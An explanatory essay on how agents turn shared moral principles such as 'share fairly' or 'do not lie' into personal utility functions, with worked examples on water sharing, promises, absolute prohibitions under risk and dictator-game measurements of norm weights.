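# From shared moral principles to personal utility functions: how agents act on common norms, and whether their readings agree enough for cooperation

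## What does it mean to turn a shared principle into a utility function?

People who live or work together usually hold some moral standards in common, such as sharing fairly, keeping promises and doing no harm. A general standard that all members of a group accept is a social principle. Because it covers many situations, it leaves out the details of each, and anyone who wants to act on it has to fill them in. They have to decide, for example, what would be fair among these particular people with this much to divide, and how much fairness matters relative to everything else they care about. Moral philosophers, economists and designers of artificial agents have all worked on how an agent turns a common standard into a ranking of its own options, though they largely use different terms. In all three fields, an agent is anything that can deliberate and then act, whether a person, a firm or a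 robot.

A norm is narrower than a principle. It is a rule about what a particular group approves or disapproves of, usually backed by a sanction. In a drought, for example, nobody waters the lawn, and the neighbours stop greeting anyone who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) includes a definition by Brennan and colleagues, under which a principle is a group's norm once many members hold attitudes that support it and many know this about one another. Sanctions are not essential, since people often follow norms even when nobody could catch them breaking one.

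A value is what a principle tells people to honour, such as fairness or safety. Researchers who study artificial agents often borrow their definition of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* adopts his account, in which values are beliefs about desirable end states or conduct. They hold across situations, guide how people judge behaviour, and differ in importance.

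Preferences belong to single agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or more worth choosing. Some economists treat a preference as only a pattern in someone's choices. Most philosophers treat it as a judgment that explains the choice, and a principle can shape a preference before anyone has acted only on that view.

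A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead to a goal, and action selection means choosing a plan or action and carrying it out. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) surveys several designs, including one in which moral principles provide a ranking that the agent must respect when it chooses between plans. The mapping is the whole translation from the social principle to the utility function that one agent uses to rank its plans.

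### What the numbers measure

An agent can have a utility function without thinking in numbers. If it can compare any two options (completeness) and its comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity), an observer can rank a finite set of options from worst to best. Any numbers that rise with that ranking are a utility function for the agent.

Numbers that only rank options are no help with risk, because they don't measure how much better one option is than the next. The standard remedy is to use lotteries. For example, a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff best could be offered a sure trip to Bangkok or a lottery between the other two cities. The chance of Cardiff is then raised until she is indifferent between the sure trip and the lottery. If that happens at three quarters, and her scale runs from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

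The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this procedure succeeds. Besides completeness and transitivity, they needed two conditions. Continuity requires that if one option ranks between two others, some lottery over those two is exactly as good as the middle option. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of some third thing never reverses the preference between them. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if the agent can be described as maximising the expected value of some utility function. To calculate expected value, multiply each possible outcome's utility by its probability and add the results. The preferences determine everything about this function except its zero and its unit, so the numbers 1, 4 and 5 describe the traveller as well as 0, 0.75 and 1 do, much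 as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Real people often violate independence, notably in a pair of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s, so the theorem is better read as a standard of consistency than as a description of how people choose.

The theorem does not provide a way to compare two people's utilities. Suppose a second traveller has exactly the same preferences as the first, including over lotteries, and we must send one to Cardiff and the other to Bangkok. On the scale from 0 to 1, both assignments add up to 1.75. But the theorem also allows us to write the second traveller's utilities as 1, 4 and 5. Sending the first traveller to Cardiff and the second to Bangkok then gives a total of 5, while the swap gives 5.75, though nobody's preferences have changed. One traveller might love Cardiff while the other finds it only the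 least bad option, and they would still make the same choices. Judging that one person gains more than another, which is called an interpersonal comparison, therefore requires a further assumption that puts both on a common scale. This matters for a principle such as "share fairly", because many versions of it depend on who gains or loses more.

Utility in this sense need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the examples of someone who would rather donate money than spend it on lavish dinners, and of a parent who would die to save a child. A utility function can include moral concerns, although whether it can represent every moral principle is disputed.

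### Six steps from principle to plan

Researchers who build agents cut the mapping at different joints. Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, split a utility function into a part that leads from actions to consequences and a part that leads from consequences to a number. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means in a given setting, its "grounding", from how much it weighs beside other values. The agent in *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* forecasts an outcome, scores it on each value and compares the scores with its priorities. Put together, and with self-interest added, these pieces make six steps:

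1. Decide which features of acts or outcomes the principle concerns.
2. Measure those features.
3. Weigh the principle against other principles.
4. Weigh it against the agent's own interests.
5. Forecast what each plan would do.
6. Search for plans and choose one.

Two sincere agents can disagree at any of them. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example that covers the first three. Four friends must choose between a private car and car sharing. They agree that power, tradition and safety are the values that matter, and each rates both options on each value from 1 (worst) to 7 (best). The second friend takes power to mean the freedom to go where he likes at any moment, so on power he gives the private car a 6 and car sharing a 2. The third friend, presumably thinking of some other feature of the trip, gives the private car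 a 2 and car sharing a 6.

People can disagree about measurement even when they consider the same feature. On safety, the first friend gives the private car a 7, while the second, who thinks he drives badly, gives it a 3. Both could be right, since the risk depends on who is driving.

The second friend then assigns a weight of 0.6 to safety and 0.2 to each of the other values. If he multiplies his ratings by these weights and adds the results, the private car scores 3.6 and car sharing 4.4. If he kept his ratings but used the first friend's weights (0.4 for power, 0.4 for tradition, 0.2 for safety), the scores would be 4.2 and 3.8, and he would choose the car.

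Weights of this kind let an agent trade one value off against another case by case. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) points out that a system of rules has to fix in advance which value wins each conflict. Using a single principle does not always help either. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024), which builds agents around the philosopher John Rawls's ideas of fairness, warns that one principle may not favour any action over another, and that several principles may favour different actions.

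Self-interest needs a separate step, because a person can know what fairness requires and still not want to give up anything for it. The economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that a person has three rankings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: one for narrow self-interest, one that adds sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may run against both. An agent's norm weight is how much of its own gain it will give up to comply with a norm. Two farmers with different norm weights may both believe that 30 units of water is a fair share, but in a dry week one takes 30 and the other takes 35.

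Agents with the same utilities can still act differently if their forecasts differ. The same encyclopedia entry describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. Being dry but encumbered is worth 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. If the walker thinks the chance of rain is 60%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it 4, so the walker takes it. A second walker with the same tastes thinks the chance is 40%, which raises the expected utility of leaving the umbrella to 6, so this walker leaves it. Forecasting is harder when a principle concerns other people, because the agent also has to predict what they will do. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, an agent considering a new norm first models everyone's interaction under it as a game, then predicts how the others would play.

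The search procedure is easy to overlook, but it can change what agents do even when their utility functions stay the same. Kampik and colleagues describe two agents, A and B, who each pick a concert. A would most enjoy Bach in B's company (worth 6 to A), and B would most enjoy Mozart in A's company (worth 4 to B). Under the simplest procedure, each agent finds the combination of choices that is best for itself and plays its own part in it. A goes to Bach and B goes to Mozart, each alone and with a utility of 1. Under a slightly more thorough procedure, the agents also look for the combination with the highest product of the two utilities. They then both go to Mozart, which is worth 3 to A and 4 to B.

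Designers make different assumptions about the step at which most real disagreement arises. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues let people differ both in what a value means and in how much it weighs. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people within a society nearly agree on what a value means, using medicine as their example, and let only the weights vary widely. This assumption makes people much easier to compare, but they tested their method on simulated societies, so their results cannot show whether it holds for human ones.

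### Two farms and one well

Two farms draw on a well that holds 90 units of water for the season. The people on both farms have sincerely accepted the rule "share fairly". Farm A has six people, and farm B has three, who dug two thirds of the well.

If fairness means equal shares for each farm, each gets 45 units. If it means equal shares for each person, each of the nine people gets 10 units, so farm A gets 60 and farm B gets 30. If it means shares in proportion to work, A gets 30 and B gets 60. A farmer could defend any of these familiar rules in good faith, but A gains most from equal shares per person and B from shares by work. When two rules apply, people tend to back the one that favours them, as an experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found for equality and reciprocity. If the farms do the same, each claims 60 units, and the well runs dry because their combined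 claim of 120 exceeds the 90 it holds.

A simple utility function shows why more conscientious farmers would not have saved it. Let each farm's utility be

utility = benefit of the water it takes − norm weight × units taken above its fair share.

Farm A enters 60 as its fair share, so when it takes 60 the second term is zero, however large the norm weight. The same holds for farm B. Raising both norm weights a hundredfold changes nothing, because each farm already fully complies with the rule as it interprets it. The farms disagree about the number to enter as "fair share", which comes from the first step of the mapping.

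The total that the farms draw depends on how their readings combine:

| Farm A's reading | Farm B: equal per farm (45) | Farm B: per head (30) | Farm B: by contribution (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal per farm (45) | 90 | 75 | 105 |
| Per head (60) | 105 | 90 | 120 |
| By contribution (30) | 75 | 60 | 90 |

When the readings match, the farms use exactly 90 units. The readings can differ in six ways, of which three overdraw the well and three leave water in it.

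Even if both farms agree that "share fairly" means shares per head, they may still disagree about how to apply it. They may disagree about measurement, such as whether to count a baby or a labourer who stays for the harvest. They may also hold competing principles, such as whether thirsty cattle should come before anyone's vegetables, whatever the shares. Their forecasts may differ too. Farm A may plan to draw more in July because it expects rain to add 20 units by August, while farm B expects none.

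### Agreement in words, in utilities and in action

The farms have agreement in words. Ask anyone on either farm what the rule is and the answer will be the same.

Agreement in utility functions is far more demanding. Two agents agree fully only if they rank every outcome and every lottery alike, so that their functions differ at most in their zero point and unit of measurement. Two farms that each want as much water as possible for themselves don't agree in this sense, because they rank the divisions of the well in opposite order. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a rougher measure called discordance, the fraction of pairs of options that two rankings order differently. Suppose that each farm ranks the three divisions of the well by how close they come to its own reading of the principle. Farm A puts 60/30 first, then 45/45, then 30/60, and Farm B has the reverse order. They disagree on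 all three pairs, so their discordance is 1, the maximum, even though both profess the same principle.

Agreement in action means that the agents choose actions that fit together. The actions need not be the same, since the well can supply 60 and 30 units as easily as 45 and 45. Agents can also agree in action when their utilities differ. Three of the four friends favour car sharing, by 4.4 to 3.6, 5.3 to 2.1 and 7 to 1, although their ratings and weights have little in common. Because different utilities can lead to the same action, we can't infer utilities directly from behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a known difficulty in inferring an agent's reward, the number that a learning agent tries to maximise over time, since many different reward functions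 explain the same behaviour. If both farms draw 45 units, the farmers may believe in equal shares, but they may also just want to avoid a quarrel, or have pumps that can't lift more.

Agents whose utilities match can still choose conflicting actions. Suppose the two farms must pump on alternate days and neither minds who gets the odd ones. If each picks at random, they choose the same days half the time. To prevent this, Kampik and colleagues give their agents a fixed order for breaking ties. In their other example, two cars reach a bottleneck that only one can enter at a time, and both count a crash as unacceptable. Under the simplest procedure, each car picks the outcome it likes best, in which the other one waits, so both drive and they crash. With a procedure that also compares their joint utility, the slower car waits and the faster one goes first, for utilities of 0.9 and 1.

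In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet if both defect they end up worse off than if both had cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation changes the payoffs so that cooperating becomes the best reply to someone who cooperates. Defecting is still the best reply to someone who defects. Two people who accept the norm and would rather cooperate can therefore still defect if each expects the other to.

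*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024) proposes a condition for cooperation that applies to the states agents' plans lead to, rather than to their utilities. Two agents with their own values can cooperate if everything that holds in the intermediate and final states of their plans is acceptable to both.

Agreement in action can break down easily when the underlying utilities differ. If driving lessons raised the second friend's safety rating for the private car from 3 to 5, the car's score would rise from 3.6 to 4.8 and he would drop out of the car share, while the third friend would stay. Knowing how far utilities agree therefore helps to predict whether actions will still fit together when circumstances change. But the benefits of cooperation come from what the parties jointly do. If the farms pump a total of 75 units, the well lasts the season,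 even if they never agree on what fairness means.

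## Can every moral principle be written as a utility function?

A utility function ranks outcomes, but many moral principles are about what people do. Someone who accepts "do not lie" may refuse to lie even when a lie would leave everyone better off, and it isn't obvious what ranking of outcomes would explain the refusal. Consequentialists don't have this problem, because they judge an act by how good its outcome is. But Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, cites a 2009 survey in which fewer than 24% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Many of the others still describe a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility. If that account of rationality is incompatible with rejecting consequentialism, an agent that plans by maximising a utility function cannot follow many of the principles that people hold.

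### Putting the act into the outcome

The standard way to reconcile moral principles with utility functions is to describe outcomes more fully. An outcome can include everything that would be true if the agent acted, including the act itself and who performed it, and not only the pleasure and pain that a traditional utilitarian counts. A shop assistant who lies to sell a coat then produces a different outcome from one who sells the same coat honestly, even if the customer never finds out, and a utility function can rank the honest sale higher.

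Philosophers use the term "consequentializing" for writing a moral principle as a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives a general method, the Footian Procedure. It starts with the acts that the principle permits and forbids in a given situation, and describes the outcome of each act so that it includes the act itself. It then ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden one. If the principle makes some permitted acts better than others, the ranking keeps that order. An agent that always picks a top-ranked outcome will do what the principle requires.

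Critics consider this a gimmick. W. D. Ross argued in 1939 that if broken promises are bad, they are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise, so the ranking gets the explanation backwards. Muñoz argues in *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (2020) that consequentialism was compelling because it looked only at how things turn out, and that a ranking on which killing is worse than letting die gives that up. Both objections count against a philosopher who uses the ranking to explain why some acts are wrong, but they matter less to someone who just needs an agent that won't lie. Seth Lazar, for example, consequentializes his own non-consequentialist theory only so that he can apply decision theory to it when information is incomplete.

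Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) argue in *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions* that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the rivals to consequentialism, but that other versions fit less easily. They conclude that the theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not quite neutral between moral theories either. They also warn that a model may match every moral verdict and still leave out the motives behind it. This worry is close to Amartya Sen's doubt that acting on principle is a way of satisfying preferences.

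Much of the difference between the versions depends on the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. A duty that an agent can weigh against other things fits these conditions, since it only adds a term to the utility function. Absolute prohibitions, principles that rank options in a circle, and principles that leave the agent a free choice all conflict with the conditions, for different reasons.

### One van and two promises

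Even a principle that can be written exactly as a utility function can give two people different functions. Common sense holds that Abe should not break a promise, even to prevent Bert and Carl from each breaking one. A ranking based only on the number of broken promises would favor Abe breaking his, because two broken promises are worse than one. Abe's utility function therefore has to rank the outcome in which only Bert and Carl break their promises above the one in which only he breaks his. A bystander has no reason to share that ranking. Such principles are agent-relative, meaning that the aim they set depends on who the agent is.

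Suppose Abe and Bert share a van. Abe has promised to move his sister's furniture on Saturday, and Bert has promised to deliver a neighbour's piano the same day. Both accept the principle "keep your own promises", so each assigns a utility of −1 to breaking one of his own promises and 0 to anyone else breaking theirs.

| Who gets the van | Abe's utility | Bert's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Abe | 0 | −1 |
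| Bert | −1 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −1 |

Abe and Bert rank the first two outcomes in opposite order. Yet they agree about the facts, what the principle means and what each of them ought to do, and they would judge any stranger's conduct alike. They have nothing left to clarify, unlike the two farms at the well, which attached different meanings to "share fairly" and could at least have tried to settle on one.

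They would have the same utility function if they accepted "keep the number of broken promises as low as possible" instead. The outcome would then be worth −1 to both of them whoever got the van, so they could toss a coin. But this principle would require Abe to break his word whenever doing so stopped two other people from breaking theirs, which common sense rejects.

The wording of an agent-relative principle can hide the conflict. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, show this with egoism, the view that each agent should pursue its own welfare. Egoism can be represented with a different property for each agent, so that Abe's welfare matters when Abe chooses and Bert's welfare matters when Bert chooses, or with a single property for everybody, "the agent's own welfare". Both representations give the same verdicts. An engineer could therefore load the same line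 of code into two robots, penalising "my broken promises", and the robots could still compete for the van.

Dietrich and List also adapt a case with higher stakes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. In their version, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine if Jim, a passer-by, kills one. They describe each option by how many people die and who kills them. A principle of minimising deaths requires Jim to accept, while one that forbids the person choosing to kill requires him to decline, in which case the captain kills ten. But the same prohibition forbids the captain from choosing to kill the ten, so two people who sincerely shared it would rank that outcome differently.

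Such principles are not rare. According to Nolan, the philosopher David Lewis thought that our moral aims are "egocentric" in a broad sense that covers concern for one's own family, country or planet. Parents who all accept "look after your children" each want their own child to get the last place at a school. How much conflict this causes depends on the circumstances. If Bert's neighbour can wait until Sunday, a plan that keeps both promises ranks first for both Abe and Bert.

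### A ban on lying, under risk

An absolute ban on lying is easy to write as a utility function when the agent knows what each option will bring. Every outcome that contains a lie gets a lower utility than every outcome that doesn't. But agents are rarely that certain. Suppose a press officer believes that lying is always wrong, but knows that she sometimes lies under hard questioning. She puts the chance that she will lie at 20% in a live television interview, 3% in a telephone interview and 1% if she reads out a statement and takes one question.

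If a lie has infinite disutility, all three options are equally bad, because infinity multiplied by 20%, 3% or 1% is still infinity. A plan to lie outright is no worse. Since the agent may choose any option that no other option beats, the strictest possible penalty permits all of them. Martin Smith (2025) illustrates the problem in *How to Model Lexical Priority* with a doctor who has three medicines for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but they carry a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously give the third, but if death has infinite disutility, all three medicines have the same expected utility.

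The difficulty is that an absolute ban on lying violates the continuity condition. Suppose the press officer ranks telling the truth with a large benefit first, telling the truth with a small benefit second and lying last. Under the ban, no lottery between the first and last options can be as good as the second. Any chance of a lie makes the lottery worse than the second option, and with no chance of a lie the lottery is just the first option, which is better.

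A finite penalty restores continuity. If a lie carries a penalty of 1,000, the expected penalties are 200, 30 and 10, and the options no longer tie. But the penalty is now an ordinary norm weight, so a benefit worth more than 1,000 justifies an outright lie. Increasing the penalty to a million only raises that threshold.

Another option is a probability threshold. The ban might rule out any plan with a 5% or greater chance of a lie and ignore smaller risks. It is hard to say why the threshold should be 5% rather than 4%. A worse problem is that it can permit two actions separately but forbid them together. Each telephone interview carries a 3% risk, so the press officer may give one to a morning paper or one to an evening paper. If the risks are independent, the chance that she lies in at least one of the two is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or about 5.9%, so she may not plan to give both.

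Michael Smith and Frank Jackson (2006) raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells in *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each of them only by shooting him. Under your moral theory, you must shoot deliberate killers but must never shoot anyone who is a threat by accident. You can't tell whether either skier is acting deliberately. If each has the same small probability p of being innocent, the probability that at least one is innocent is 2p − p², which can exceed the threshold even when p does not.

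If an absolutist judges each shot separately, killing the two skiers with two shots would be permissible, but killing both with a single bullet would be forbidden. Yet the same people would die, and they would be just as likely to be innocent. Likewise, the press officer could take a separate call from each reporter but not one conference call with both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied in 2008 that the threshold should apply to each potential victim. No reporter faces more than a 3% risk of hearing a lie, so both interviews are permissible, however the officer schedules them. This solves the two-skier case, but the problem returns if the same reporter calls twice. Michael Huemer also pointed out that such a rule favours spreading risks over many people. The press officer would have to prefer a 4% risk of lying to each of 100 reporters over a 6% risk of lying to just one, even though the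 first option makes at least one lie about 98% likely.

### Can lying still come first?

Another defence replaces the single number with two. One principle has lexical priority over another if no number of violations of the second can outweigh one violation of the first. An agent can model this by scoring each plan with two numbers and comparing plans on the second only when they tie on the first. For the press officer, the first number is minus the expected number of lies, and the second covers everything else. Her three options score −0.2, −0.03 and −0.01 on the first number, so she reads out the statement, which scores highest.

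This breaks the ties but makes her fanatical. The second number matters only when the risks of lying are exactly equal, which almost never happens, so she would give up any benefit to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999%. In Martin Smith's version, someone who gives lives priority over headaches may not drive to the pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, because every drive carries a tiny risk of killing someone.

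The philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach proposed in 2018 that agents should leave very small risks out of the calculation. Smith builds on the idea and shows how it can go wrong. For example, an agent has a pile of ten million identical pills, of which one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. If the agent may ignore risks below one in five million, it may hand a pill to a friend. If ten of the pills are poisoned, the answer depends on how the agent counts outcomes. If it counts poisoning as one outcome, the probability is one in a million, and the agent must take it into account. If it counts each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million, and the agent may ignore them all. If it also counts each painkiller separately, every possible result of handing over a pill is below the threshold, so the agent has nothing left to calculate.

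Lee-Stronach tried to prevent this by comparing each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome. That keeps the calculation from collapsing, but Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change the verdict. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, raises a similar objection and concludes that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously impairs rational decision-making.

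Smith proposes deciding which risks to ignore by how abnormal they are, meaning how much explanation they would need if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a sound car would need explaining, so the driver may ignore that risk. Catching an infection during a particular second in a quarantine ward would not need explaining, so that risk can't be ignored on this basis, even though its probability is tiny. Unlike probability, abnormality doesn't shrink when an outcome is divided into more specific ones. An event that could happen in either of two ways is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two.

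This deals with the two interviews. If a lie in either one would be abnormal enough to ignore, so would a lie in at least one of them, and doing both is permissible if doing each is. But the same reasoning seems to cover a thousand interviews with a 3% chance of a lie in each, where at least one lie is practically certain. The pills raise a different problem. Drawing the one poisoned pill at random needs no special explanation, so the agent may not ignore that possibility, however large the pile. A person could then be allowed to take a drive but forbidden to hand over a pill that is no more likely to kill anyone.

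The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to keep ordinary utilities, developed by Lazar, Lee-Stronach and others, which puts a ceiling on the value of everything except the prohibition. Suppose the benefits of a plan never add up to more than 100, however many people it helps, and a lie has a disvalue of 1,000. Then no benefit can justify a lie that is certain, as the absolutist wants, but a large enough benefit can justify a risk of lying of up to 10%, because 10% of 1,000 is 100. This also resolves the puzzle of the two interviews, which together have an expected disvalue of 60 and are worth giving if their combined benefit is greater.

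The ceiling distorts choices near the top of the scale, though. Suppose saving n lives is worth 100n/(n + 100). Saving 900 people is worth 90, and saving everyone on Earth is worth almost 100. An agent with this function would rather save 900 people for certain than take an 89% chance of saving everyone. Agents can also choose different ceilings and penalties. If a second press officer also caps benefits at 100 but sets the penalty for a lie at 10,000, the two officers will agree whenever they know what will happen, and both can truthfully say they would never lie for any benefit. But the first may accept a valuable interview with a 5% risk of a lie, which the second will refuse.

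Some deontologists, who hold that duties and rights limit what we may do to bring about good outcomes, reject expected utility altogether. If a driver recklessly endangers a pedestrian but hits nobody, they may think he has still wronged her, which makes the outcome worse than if he had driven safely. But in standard decision theory, the utility of what happens can't depend on how likely something else was. Designers who use a principle as a filter, removing forbidden plans before the agent ranks the rest, don't need to assign a utility to a violation, but they still have to decide how much risk of a violation to allow.

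### Permission to do less than the best

Lazar is among the deontologists who want to keep a form of decision theory. In *Duty and Doubt*, he uses utility to measure how strongly an agent's reasons support an outcome, whether or not those reasons concern happiness. He rejects one popular argument for maximising utility, that it yields the most utility in the long run, because deontologists don't think that later good results always justify the means. He also has a practical motive, since engineers build artificial agents on probability and decision theory, and he expects those agents will all be consequentialists unless there is a deontological version.

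His main departure from the standard theory concerns sacrifice. Suppose I have the last ticket for a play and would get 5 units of pleasure from it, while you would get 6. A consequentialist who counts only pleasure has to say that I am obliged to give you the ticket. Most people would say that giving it to you is generous but optional.

A single utility function has trouble representing optional acts. Suppose I may either keep a ticket or give it to you. If I may only do what ranks highest, the two options must be exactly tied. But then the smallest improvement to giving, such as a free programme for you, would break the tie and oblige me to give the ticket away. It seems unlikely that a free programme could turn a generous act into a duty.

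One solution, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses two rankings and counts an act as wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. The first ranking counts only other people's utility, and the second counts everyone's but gives the agent's own ten times the weight. If I keep the ticket, I score 0 on the first and 50 on the second, and if I give it away, I score 6 on both. Neither option ranks higher on both, so I may do either. If you would get 51 units from the play, giving you the ticket would rank higher on both and I would have to do it. The entry acknowledges that the multiplier of ten is arbitrary, but the theory needs some such number to set the point at which a sacrifice becomes too much to demand.

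Lazar keeps one moral scale but loosens the rule for choosing, so that an agent may pass over the best act when it would require too much sacrifice. On either approach, a principle can leave an agent's choice open even after all the numbers are set. Two ticket holders with the same principle, weights and tastes can act differently and both comply, so anyone who has to plan around them needs to know more than their moral views.

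### What matters, and how it matters

Dietrich and List take an even simpler example from Sen, about good manners. At a dinner party, it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, you may take the medium or the small one. If the big piece has gone, the medium piece is the biggest, so only the small one is polite to take. No single ranking of the pieces fits both situations, because the first requires the medium and small pieces to be tied and the second requires the small one to rank higher.

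You could relabel the options, so that "the medium piece when a bigger one is there" and "the medium piece when it is the biggest" count as different options. If every option in every situation has its own label, a ranking can reproduce any list of verdicts, so this method can work for any principle. But the ranking then only restates the list, and it contains no guidance for a party that isn't on the list yet.

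Dietrich and List propose to represent a moral theory by two components instead. The first specifies which properties of the options matter in each situation. The second, a weighing relation, specifies which sets of properties outweigh which others. An available option x is permissible in situation K if N(x, K), the set of relevant properties x has in K, outweighs or ties with N(y, K) for every available option y. In the cake example, the only relevant property is "biggest on offer", and not having it outweighs having it.

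This can also make sense of choices that seem to run in a circle. In one of Dietrich and List's examples, an agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. These options are assumed to be worth 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 units of welfare, respectively. Many people would help the 10,000 rather than the one, and the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. No transitive ranking of the three options fits these choices. Dietrich and List therefore add a second property, disrespect. An option is disrespectful if choosing it makes somebody lose very much more than anyone would lose under an alternative. Helping the billions is disrespectful when the alternative is to save a life, but not when it is to prevent a considerable impairment. If every option that isn't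 disrespectful ranks above every option that is, and greater welfare decides the rest, all three choices follow from a single transitive order. When all three options are available, the agent should help the 10,000.

Dietrich and List show that a very large class of moral theories has a representation of this kind, including many that no ranking of the original options can capture. So for almost any principle, some formula will reproduce its verdicts if the designer can choose which properties go into it. The drawback is that different properties can produce the same verdicts. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories, including consequentialism, recommend the same acts for different reasons. Some philosophers think the difference matters little in such cases. Dietrich and List reply that anyone who cares why an act is right should care which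 theory is correct.

If a utility function matched a moral principle's verdicts in every possible situation, the reasons behind those verdicts would make no difference to an agent's behaviour, but nobody has seen every possible situation. Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, imagines someone who prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste. If the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones, a model based only on cup colour predicts the choice as well as one based on taste, but it fails once coffee comes in a blue cup.

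The same can happen with a shared principle. Suppose that three farms, each with four people, share a well that supplies 90 units of water a year. Each farm takes 30 units, and everyone calls this fair. One farmer believes in equal shares per farm and another in equal shares per person, but they have always agreed on the allocation because the farms have the same number of people. Then three people leave one of the farms. The first farmer still wants 30 units for each farm, while the second now wants 40 for each of the two larger farms and 10 for the smaller one. Neither has changed his mind, and nobody could have detected the difference from their past decisions, however many were recorded.

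## How do people weigh a norm against their own gain?

The two farmers who agreed on a fair share of water but took different amounts differed in their norm weights. Experimental economists have tried to measure such weights in real people, usually with the dictator game. In this game, the dictator receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, but most give something.

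The usual way to model this adds a second term to the dictator's utility:

utility = own payoff + norm weight × social appropriateness

Social appropriateness is a score for each act, from −1 if people in the group regard it as very inappropriate to +1 if they regard it as very appropriate. In this formula, the norm weight is how much payoff one point on that scale is worth to the person.

Suppose a person divides 10 units between themselves and someone else, and the norm score is +1 for an equal split and −1 for keeping everything. If the person's norm weight is w, keeping everything is worth 10 − w to them and splitting equally is worth 5 + w, so they prefer the equal split only if w is greater than 2.5. Someone with a norm weight of 2 keeps everything (8 against 7), and someone with a norm weight of 3 splits equally (8 against 7).

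People can also differ in what they think the norm says. For example, suppose Ann and Ben each keep all 10 units. Ann has a norm weight of 2 and agrees that keeping everything scores −1. Ben has a norm weight of 3, but he thinks keeping everything is only mildly rude and scores it −0.5, so keeping everything is worth 8.5 to him and the equal split is worth 8. Ben would split the money if someone persuaded him that keeping it was as bad as Ann thinks, whereas Ann already holds that view and keeps it anyway. An observer who assumed that both scored the act the same way would wrongly conclude that Ben's norm weight was below 2.5. And if everyone thought that a dictator who had earned the money was entitled to it, even a dictator with a very large norm weight would keep it all.

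### Paying people to agree

The formula requires appropriateness scores. To measure them, Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, paid people to match one another's ratings. The 199 participants read about a dictator game and rated every possible act on a four-point scale, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers then picked one act at random and paid a bonus of $5 or $10 to everyone who had given it the most common rating in their session. This gave participants a reason to report what they expected others to say instead of their personal opinions, which may not match any shared norm.

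Some of the raters read about a dictator who starts with $10 and may give any of it away. The rest read about a dictator and a recipient who start with $5 each, where the dictator may give or take up to $5. Both dictators can reach exactly the same final splits, but the average ratings differed:

| Final split (dictator, recipient) | Rating when the dictator starts with $10 | Rating when both start with $5 |
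|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

With these ratings, an equal split becomes better than keeping everything at a norm weight of about 3.0 in the giving game and 2.7 in the taking game, so more people should choose the equal split in the taking game. Krupka and Weber tested this with 106 new dictators, who played for real money and did not know about the ratings. Excluding the few who gave more than half, 17% chose the equal split in the giving game and 37% in the taking game.

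Based on these choices, people would give up an estimated $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate. Those acts are two points apart in appropriateness, so the norm weight is about $2.83 per point. A person with exactly that weight would keep all the money in the giving game and leave the recipient's $5 alone in the taking game.

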